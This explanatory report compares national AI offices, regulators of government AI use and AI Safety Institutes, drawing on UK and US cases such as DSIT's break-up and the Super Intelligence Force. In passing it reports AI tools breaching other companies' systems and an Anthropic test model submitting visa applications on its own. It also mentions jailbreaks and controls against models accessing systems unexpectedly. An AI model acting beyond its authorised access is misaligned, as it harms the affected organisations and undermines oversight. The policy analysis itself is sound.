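# National AI Offices, Regulators of Government AI Use and AI Safety Institutes: Whether to Create Them and How Their Mandates Differ

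## The three kinds of government AI body

Governments have responded to artificial intelligence by passing laws and creating three kinds of public body. A central AI office sits at or near the centre of government, sets the national AI strategy and coordinates departments. A regulator of government AI use makes or enforces rules on how public authorities buy and use AI. An AI Safety Institute, or AISI, is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate.

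The three bodies' everyday work has little in common. For example, if an industry ministry wants to let companies train AI on hospital records and the health ministry objects, a central AI office gets them to agree on a single policy or takes the dispute to the head of government. This work requires influence with ministers but few engineers.

Suppose a welfare agency has bought software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. A regulator of government AI use would check how often the software wrongly flags honest claimants, whether an official reviews a flagged case before payments stop, and whether the agency has told the public that the system exists. If the law allows, the regulator can order the agency to switch the software off.

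An AI Safety Institute deals with the companies that build AI models. It tests models before their public release, which is called pre-deployment testing, and runs similar tests on models already released. To measure how well a model can hack, for example, staff give it flawed software and count how often it breaks in. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a joint British and American assessment of one model's hacking ability. One of its measures, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can develop a complete working attack.

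*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, uses much the same division. It checks separately for a coordinating body, an authority with legal powers over AI, and a safety institute. The second category is broader than regulators of government AI use because it also includes authorities that regulate private companies.

### Names and the questions behind them

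A government AI body's name is a poor guide to what it does. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can penalise companies. Britain's Office for AI was a policy team without that power, although *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) says the 2021 national strategy gave it a role in "monitoring and effective governance". The word "institute" is also unreliable. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that Japan announced its AI Safety Institute would do no research and development, while Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing Digital Trust Centre.

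The names of these bodies also change with politics. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. President Trump later signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and by October 2026 the center was called CAISSI. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and the vice president and treasury secretary are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its membership makes it look more like a coordinating group at the centre of government than the military branch its name suggests.

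Five questions sort these bodies more reliably than their titles do.

1. What does it oversee? Possible answers include the plans of other ministries, the software that public authorities run, a handful of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) or an entire market. The tasks that a government formally gives a body are its mandate. The powers to carry them out are a separate matter, and often missing.

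2. What can it compel? The EU AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, point out. Britain's institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

3. How does it get its information? A body without legal powers depends on voluntary access, an arrangement in which a developer lets it test a model without any obligation to do so. Such access can stop overnight. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The depth of access matters too. A tester who can only send a model questions and read its answers (black-box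 access) learns less than one who can examine its internal workings (white-box access).

4. To whom does it report? A unit that answers to the prime minister can settle disputes that a unit three levels down in a science ministry cannot. Where a body sits in the state is its placement.

5. Who controls its money and staff? This can differ from the reporting line: a body may publish its findings to parliament while a minister sets its budget and picks its director. The safest position is a statutory footing, meaning that an act of the legislature lays down the body's existence, duties or powers, and no minister or president can undo them alone. Britain's institute lacks one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates its resilience as "strained" for this reason, noting that the government renamed it within 15 months and changed its scope by political decision.

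### Evaluating a model and regulating it

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do, while regulating it means setting rules its developer must follow and having some means of enforcing them. People confuse the two because the word "testing" is used for both.

In the hacking test, a typical AI Safety Institute only measures the success rate and its margin of error. Before that result can have legal force, somebody has to decide what rate is too high, and a law has to attach a consequence to exceeding it, such as a delayed release. An authority then needs the power to impose the consequence, and has to defend its decision if the developer goes to court.

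Britain made this distinction from the start. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The reason was partly scientific. The paper conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work, and it named evaluators' tendency to underestimate models as a research problem. A model that fails a hacking test may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have failed to draw out the skill, and an official certificate of safety would hide that uncertainty.

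Government testing of AI models can be formal without amounting to regulation. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the Trump administration finalized the details of tests that measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The tests were voluntary. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced them did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use.

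Araujo and colleagues considered whether an AI safety institute should also be a regulator. An institute without regulatory powers can stay small, avoid much of the procedure that fairness requires of a regulator, and keep the goodwill of the companies whose models it needs to see. On the other hand, a regulator with its own testers could write technically sounder rules. Other concerns are capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it watches, and the risk that a comfortable voluntary arrangement weakens support for binding rules. They thought it "quite likely" that institutes in most jurisdictions would do better not to regulate.

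Their own account complicates that advice, though. They suggest that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. If so, companies grant voluntary access partly because they might otherwise be compelled to, and a government that plainly has no intention of regulating loses some of that leverage.

### Bletchley and the first wave

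The institutes grew out of a British taskforce. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models, and in September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary described it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) as a "more permanent structure" for the taskforce. The testing body and the policy office were separate from the first week. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the policy work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and building up Britain's AI capabilities.

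The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, establishing a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the second day's session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as endorsing tests of frontier models before and after release. China is not on the list. The statement created no legal duty and left each government to act within its own legal framework.

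Britain launched its institute as its contribution to this effort, and the United States announced its own at the same summit (NIST, 2023). Britain gave three main reasons for a state body in the institute's founding paper: developers tested their own models to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests, such as those on weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The founders otherwise had to improvise, and a year later the AI Safety Institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be.

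Japan followed in February 2024, and by that October Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute. They singled out the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" with common traits. All three were government bodies focused on technical expertise; the American institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback. They concentrated on the safety of advanced models, left the rest of AI policy to others and had no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, which fed into research, standards development and cooperation with companies and other governments. Araujo and colleagues excluded the EU AI Office from the group because it had a much broader mandate and enforcement powers.

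The resemblance was looser in practice, as the details that Araujo and colleagues collected show.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry |
| Funding | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/25 | Unclear |
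| Evaluation work by October 2024 | Significant published results | The most detailed plans, no published overview of results | Plans to draw on other institutes' evaluations |

Only one of the three had published significant results from the activity that supposedly defined them all. The study appeared less than a year after the founding summit and relied heavily on mission statements and plans, so it is better evidence of what the founders wanted than of how the model works.

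It also collected early objections. Some critics held that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school, and that the chosen methods neglected bias and fairness. Others saw a threat to innovation. A third complaint was that the institutes might duplicate the work of established standards organisations, and of one another if each new institute ran the same general tests. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes specialise to avoid this. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, might work on the governance of computing power, given their place in the semiconductor supply chain.

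The British and American institutes of the first wave have both changed. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has since moved to the centre of government and describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The American body's purpose has changed more. According to NIST, its tasks now include representing the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", which is closer to trade policy than to safety research. Both bodies remain governmental and technical, but they have kept less of the exclusive focus on safety that gave the first wave its name.

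### Leaving AI to existing authorities

A government can also create none of these bodies and leave AI to its existing ministries and regulators. The medicines agency would then judge diagnostic software, the financial supervisor would judge lending models, and the data protection authority would investigate the welfare agency's fraud tool. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* places the United States nearer this pattern, with sector-specific bodies of limited power, and the EU nearer centralised oversight. Existing regulators already hold legal powers and know what harm looks like in their own field. Even Araujo and colleagues, who favour safety institutes, think that sectoral agencies will handle most of AI's effects better. The arrangement is weakest for general-purpose models. The same model can assess a loan application and help someone attack a water company, yet no sector regulator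 is responsible for testing it before release, and a dozen regulators would have to compete for the few people able to do so. This is a good argument for a shared pool of testers but a much weaker one for a new regulator, because existing authorities could act on the testers' findings. Whether frontier developers should have their own regulator is a separate dispute in Britain.

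## The United Kingdom's Office for AI, a central office that was absorbed

Britain has left most AI regulation to its existing regulators. At first it relied on a small central office, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2018, to coordinate the policy. Ministers later merged the office into a new technology department, which a new prime minister broke up in July 2026.

### A unit shared by two departments

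The office began as part of an industrial policy, the AI Sector Deal, which the UK government agreed with more than 50 companies and organisations and announced on 26 April 2018. It was worth almost £1 billion, including almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of new public money for AI research. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the office was to "create and deliver the AI strategy". A new AI Council of figures from business and academia was to oversee progress. The deal's total does not indicate the office's own budget, since the money went to research, training and industry.

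The departments for business and for digital and culture shared the office and jointly advertised for someone to run it. The advertised salary was £65,000 to £80,000 (Computer Weekly, *Government bulks up on AI personnel*), and the contract was for two years (UKAuthority, *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge*). The post was at deputy director grade, the lowest in the senior civil service and three below the permanent secretary who runs a department. Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, got the job in May. According to Research Professional News (2018), she had to draw up an implementation plan for each part of the deal and decide how to measure progress. These were programme management duties, and they gave her little power over other ministries.

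The office's mandate soon outgrew its rank. It had to oversee the implementation of the entire National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan for investing in AI, spreading its use through the economy and regulating it. But the office still belonged to two departments, and a third, the Cabinet Office, led on the government's own use of AI.

In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes it as an attempt to represent technology in cabinet without filtering it through the priorities of business, education or culture. The office now had one secretary of state instead of two. By April 2024 the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page held only a notice that the office was "now part of the AI Policy Directorate"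 in DSIT. Ministers could absorb the office without anyone's permission because it had no statutory footing.

### The white paper's central functions

The office's most ambitious plan was a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which it published with DSIT in March 2023. The paper proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, with no new regulator. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Regulators would at first have no legal duty to apply them.

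Regulators might interpret the principles differently or leave problems to one another. For instance, software that ranks job applicants raises questions of both data protection and discrimination, and the two regulators responsible may each wait for the other to act.

To prevent this, the white paper gave government itself a set of "central functions". Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and check whether a regulator had the powers to deal with each one. Where none did, they would raise the gap with regulators or ministers. They would also help regulators apply the principles consistently and report on whether the arrangement was working. The remaining, lighter functions were scanning for new developments, helping companies test products under a regulator's supervision, educating the public and keeping British rules compatible with foreign ones.

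The government delivered some of this. In February 2024 it said that it had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors. It promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Several did, including the data protection and competition authorities. A central unit could therefore get regulators to publish their plans with only a ministerial letter.

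The search for gaps has a worse record. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that people harmed by AI would fall through the resulting gaps without redress. The committee, whose members come from both houses of parliament, had heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It was arguing for a new regulator, which gave it a motive to stress the gaps, but the white paper had promised coordination three and a half years earlier.

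Even when a gap is found, a regulator that lacks the power to close it usually needs Parliament to grant that power, and the government had shelved its own AI bill. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government was still relying on summits and testing institutes and had no new regulatory framework.

### What departments disclosed about their algorithms

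The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a better test of what a central unit can obtain without enforcement, because anyone can count the records that public bodies publish under it. The standard calls for a record of each algorithmic tool a body uses. Central units other than the Office for AI ran it, first from the Cabinet Office and later from DSIT, but they depended on the same kind of persuasion.

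The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* deliberately defines an algorithmic tool broadly, as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem. Each record has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records include details of the training data, the underlying technology and the handling of risks. A claimant whose benefits had stopped could learn from such a record that fraud-detection software existed and how officials were supposed to check it.

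The first version of the standard appeared in November 2021. Pilots during 2022 produced six records from central government, police forces and regulators, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. In February 2024 the government made the standard a requirement for departments. The requirement was policy, not law, so departments faced no penalty for ignoring it, and many were slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, found only 33 records in January 2025.

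The government then gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish records of all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. The OECD reports that they met the deadline, and by April 2026 the total stood at 125.

A general requirement produced a few dozen records in its first year. The count rose much faster once there was a list of tools and a deadline, presumably because missing records became easy to spot. This is encouraging for central offices, which can set deadlines even when they cannot issue fines.

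The figure of 125 may be too low, because departments identified the tools themselves and a central unit without powers of inspection cannot easily tell whether they left any out. The commitment also excluded the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services people deal with. Departments can therefore meet the commitment in full while much of the government's AI stays off the register.

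*Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), a National Audit Office report, had already found that 37% of 87 public bodies surveyed had deployed AI, while 21% had a strategy for it. A year later the Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also found that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk legacy computer systems still had no funding for repairs. A unit that writes standards can do little about this lack of funding, because the Treasury controls the budget.

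### The rise and break-up of DSIT

After Labour won the 2024 election, the new government moved the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, from the Cabinet Office into DSIT. According to Penketh of BCS, the professional body for computing, two other teams moved too: the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. Britain came closest to putting one minister in charge of AI in the roughly two years when a single secretary of state was responsible for AI policy, the government's digital services and the AI Security Institute.

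Opinions of the department varied. Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had a clear logic and was starting to establish itself, though she conceded that it had struggled at first to influence the rest of government. She was writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how the British state works. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director there whom Ball quotes, was more critical, citing low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress in key areas. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* mentions a long series of interim leaders.

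Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days announced the end of DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where most of the department's work would go, and Ball added some details on AI.

| Responsibility | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | The Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
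| Government Digital Service and Incubator for AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation, emerging technologies, wider AI adoption and preparedness | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Britain's new central AI office is the AI Taskforce, inside the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Its job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. It is far better connected than its 2018 predecessor, the Office for AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as the taskforce's senior official. He is two grades above the Office for AI's first head.

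It is less clear who is in charge. The Cabinet Office announced that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would lead the Taskforce, which reports both to him and to the cabinet secretary, the country's top civil servant. Ilott also leads it, and Vallance chairs it. Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member, and he divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Neither department includes the Government Digital Service, whose engineers would do much of the work of bringing AI into public services.

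The Taskforce's original remit was also lopsided. The July announcement was about growth and better public services, and mentioned the AI Security Institute only as another unit to move. The emphasis had changed by 30 November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported Burnham's warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. It also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government.

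### The case for and against a central office

Supporters of a central AI office want a single owner for AI policy, who notices issues that no department covers and can take disputes to the head of government. The break-up of DSIT removed that single owner. Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI together with digital infrastructure and the government's own technology, and that three departments with wider briefs will find this much harder. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warns against separating AI policy from policy on the data it depends on. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant whom Ball interviewed, said that people in the field would have to speak to three times as many officials as before. These are predictions from the first days of the new structure, several of them by people who had lost familiar contacts, but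 they all rest on the idea that dividing responsibility for AI makes coordination harder.

The value of being close to the prime minister is less certain, and the Government Digital Service is the best evidence on it. Ball attributes the service's early success, after its creation in 2011, to the power of the Cabinet Office, which let it pressure reluctant departments. Dunlop points out that the service also struggled to carry out digital transformation from within the Cabinet Office. Both can be right. In its early years the service had a determined minister behind it and a say over whether departments could spend money on new computer systems. It was still in the Cabinet Office when that backing weakened. A central office seems to need something it can withhold from departments, such as spending approval, and being near the prime minister does not automatically provide that.

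Opponents point out that AI affects every department. When it announced the end of DSIT, the government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong with the industries and services that use them. Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, also for the Institute for Government, welcomes a stronger centre but wants it to do only what nobody else can. He describes the old Cabinet Office as bloated with functions that didn't fit elsewhere. On this view, the centre should decide the national position on AI, while the people who run hospitals should continue to choose their own diagnostic software.

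This argument is persuasive about adoption, provided that departments have people who understand the technology. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, says the receiving departments "may lack capacity" to give DSIT's subjects enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

Dunlop estimates that reorganisations of this type can cost up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, new computer systems and the alignment of salaries. That is a general figure, not an estimate for DSIT. The delay may matter more. One consultant told Ball that he expected to get no work done with the government before September or October. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, thought a reorganisation like this would take 12 months, which he called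 "an eternity in AI" and equated with three generations of frontier models. DSIT lasted just over three years, and Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* observes that Whitehall mergers take years to settle down.

All of this is a stronger argument against moving a central office than against having one. But a central office in Britain is hard to protect from being moved, because a prime minister can rearrange departments without an act of parliament, and an office close to one prime minister is an obvious candidate for redesign by the next.

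The last objection is that coordination without money or legal power is weak, and the British record mostly supports it. Central units obtained plans from regulators and records from departments, but they did not close the gaps between regulators or pay to replace old computer systems. The government says that the AI Taskforce will learn from the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister. But that unit had billions of pounds to obtain one product, while the AI Taskforce has to change how other ministries work, largely through budgets that those ministries control. Burnham's committee could make them cooperate, but only while the prime minister cares enough to chair it.

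## The White House as a central AI office

British ministers could absorb the Office for AI because no statute protected it. The United States has tried central offices with and without that protection. In 2020 Congress passed an act creating an office inside the White House, which still exists in law but has had little influence. Since 2025 President Trump has relied mainly on people he picks himself, first an "AI czar" and then a task force of senior officials that has plenty of influence but may be gone by mid-February.

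### The National AI Initiative Office

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. According to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, the act required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, to coordinate a national programme supporting American leadership in AI research. The act also required OSTP's director to set up a National AI Initiative Office to do the daily work.

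The act requires the head of that office to support a committee of federal agencies and another of outside experts, act as the government's contact point on AI for companies, universities and states, keep the public informed, and encourage agencies and industry to use the results of federal research. These duties don't give the office power over any department. If two agencies planned to fund nearly identical AI institutes, for example, the office could bring them together to discuss their plans but could not cancel either one.

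The act set no staffing level or budget for the office. It called for "sufficient staff", some of them on loan from other agencies, and required OSTP to estimate what each agency would contribute. The office therefore depended on people and money from the agencies it was supposed to coordinate.

OSTP opened the office in January 2021, days before Trump's first term ended, with the computer scientist Lynne Parker as its first director. The Biden administration kept the office, and Parker stayed until 2022. The office has since become hard to distinguish from OSTP. When the House Science Committee listed the agencies with work under the act in January 2026, it credited OSTP with the coordination and did not list the office separately. Congress had not repealed the act, and the committee was considering how to renew it.

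The act's instructions to other agencies produced more. NIST wrote a voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks. The National Science Foundation set up a task force on sharing computing power with researchers and launched a pilot in 2024. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building on the pilot. The act required NIST to write a framework but did not prevent a later president from seeking changes to it, and the plan also recommended that NIST remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

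### The AI czars

In the United States, a "czar" is an adviser the president puts in charge of an issue that spans several departments. The title has no legal meaning, and the holder's influence comes from the president.

Trump's first AI czar was the venture capitalist David Sacks, who started in January 2025. He kept his position at his investment firm and served as a special government employee, a status for people who are supposed to work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked in 2025 whether he had exceeded that limit.

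By late September 2026, Trump needed a new AI czar. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* on 29 September that it was unclear whether naming one was a White House priority. Within a week, the job had gone to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. No law creates the post, so a president can leave it empty indefinitely.

### The Super Intelligence Force

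On 4 October Trump also put Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows a September order in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but in federal usage it now means AI in general. The State Department changed the wording in its emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). The National AI Initiative Office can presumably keep its name because it was set by an act of Congress.

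The Force has to coordinate federal work on AI so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It must also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, but four other officials lead it. They divided the work at the first meeting on 15 October, as Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes.

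| Leader | Regular job | Task on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force and, with the National Cyber Director, oversees an accord with AI companies |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Reporting of incidents and the response to them |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency | Critical infrastructure |
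| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law | Law enforcement and responsibility |

No act of Congress created the Force, and the White House does not appear to have published a budget or named a legal basis for it. The Force can work this way for a while because its leaders already run organisations with staff, money and legal powers, but a permanent agency could hardly do so. The Force cannot fine a company, for instance, but Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force started a 120-day clock when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

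### What it did in its first two months

Most of the Force's visible work has been with companies. On 29 September, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is a four-point safety plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

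Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards). Participants at the 15 October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

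The White House has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. Sacks, the former AI czar, is leading the study, according to Reuters.

On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed deadlines for the accord, which had set none. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for the controls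 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

British departments published far more records of their algorithms once they had a deadline, and these dates may help in the same way. In January, anyone can ask which of the six companies has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire one on time and still learn nothing for a year.

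The Force has produced fewer public results on its original task of coordinating the government. Kupor suggested in October that it might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but said it was too early to know what it would recommend.

### An intelligence chief as AI czar

As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees a large group of intelligence agencies, most of which belong to other departments, and has to make them work together. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that he is expected to do the same for the Force. Clayton also sees secret intelligence on foreign AI projects and on attempts to steal or misuse American models, which a science adviser might receive late or not at all. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, so he knows how auditors and board committees work.

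Combining the jobs also has drawbacks. Each could be full-time, and a crisis abroad would leave less time for AI. An intelligence director is also likely to see AI mainly as a security problem. The Force has committees for incidents, infrastructure and law enforcement, but it sends questions about jobs and the economy to the Department of Labor. If Clayton's view of a model rests on classified evidence, companies and outside researchers will struggle to challenge it. A developer that reports an incident to the Force is also reporting it to the head of American intelligence, which its foreign customers may dislike.

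The arrangement is fragile too. If Trump replaced his intelligence director, he would probably have to find a new AI czar as well.

### Is it better to be close to the president?

The Force's closeness to the president gives it authority that the National AI Initiative Office never had. Its leaders can commit their own agencies in a meeting and take disputes with other departments to Trump or Wiles. This closeness probably helps with companies too. Six of the world's most valuable developers agreed to dates within two months, and they would have had less reason to do so for a mid-level official in a science office.

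It has not ended the disagreements inside the government. Curi describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow developers down or reduce competition. Both camps now hold important positions. The Force reports to Wiles, Michael runs incident reporting, and Sacks leads the risk study. Trump can settle their disputes, but his officials have an incentive to tell him what he wants to hear. Kupor said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else". Such agreement is useful for carrying out a policy, but a study of AI's risks should be able to reach conclusions that the president dislikes.

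The administration avoids legislation mainly because AI is developing so quickly. Kupor argues that rules based on today's knowledge could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. Trump also fears that restrictions would help China. A task force can move faster than Congress. This one issued a warning in October and had dates from the companies in December. But Kupor's argument is about rules for AI, and a law that creates a coordinating office need not contain any. The 2020 act gave an office duties and a place in government without regulating how models are built. Congress could likewise give the Force a permanent staff and a duty to report.

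Kupor and his colleagues also think that securities law gives the accord more force than it seems to have. They argue that a company which tells investors that an outside auditor monitors its models may be liable if this is false, and that directors who receive a bad audit find it harder to claim ignorance. This gives companies a reason to be honest about their audits, but securities law is meant to protect investors, so a hospital that lost its records to a rogue AI agent would have to seek compensation by other means.

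Critics of czars usually object that they escape congressional oversight. Senator Robert Byrd wrote in a 2009 letter to President Obama, a fellow Democrat, that White House advisers rarely testify, often withhold information by claiming executive privilege, and take over work that the law gives to Senate-confirmed officials. Sacks fitted this description well, but OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, does not. The Senate confirmed Kratsios in March 2025, and he was the only witness at the House hearing in January 2026, where one of the set questions was how OSTP was coordinating federal agencies.

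The Force falls in between. All four of its leaders hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so congressional committees can call them to testify. But the senators who questioned Clayton in July were on the intelligence committee and were considering him for a different job. Different committees oversee the FTC and the Pentagon, and none of them is responsible for the Force as a whole. No law requires it to publish its findings or account for its spending. Ferguson's position is a further problem. Congress designed the FTC as an independent commission, but its chairman now helps lead a White House group that is negotiating with companies he may have to investigate.

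A body close to the president is also easy to discard. The Initiative Office survived a change of president days after it opened, although it later faded. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the date by which the companies' board committees aim to meet. Unless Trump extends it, the officials who negotiated the accord's deadlines will have little time to act on the results.

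## How the US budget office regulates federal agencies' use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. It is the closest thing the United States has to a regulator of government AI use, while the Super Intelligence Force deals mainly with the companies that build AI. OMB's rules require agencies to test their riskiest AI systems and switch off any that fall short. However, each agency checks its own compliance, and several large departments gave no public sign of meeting the latest deadline.

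### OMB's authority over agencies

OMB issues its orders as memoranda, which are not laws, but agency heads have to follow them because they work for the president. The AI memoranda also rest partly on acts of Congress. The Biden administration's main one, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. A new president can therefore rewrite the memoranda but cannot cancel the duties that Congress set in those acts.

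OMB also influences agencies through the budget. Agencies send it their spending requests every year, and it decides which ones go into the president's budget proposal to Congress. An agency that wants $50 million for new software therefore has good reason to stay on good terms with OMB. But this leverage is informal, and the current AI rules set no fine or budget cut for an agency that breaks them.

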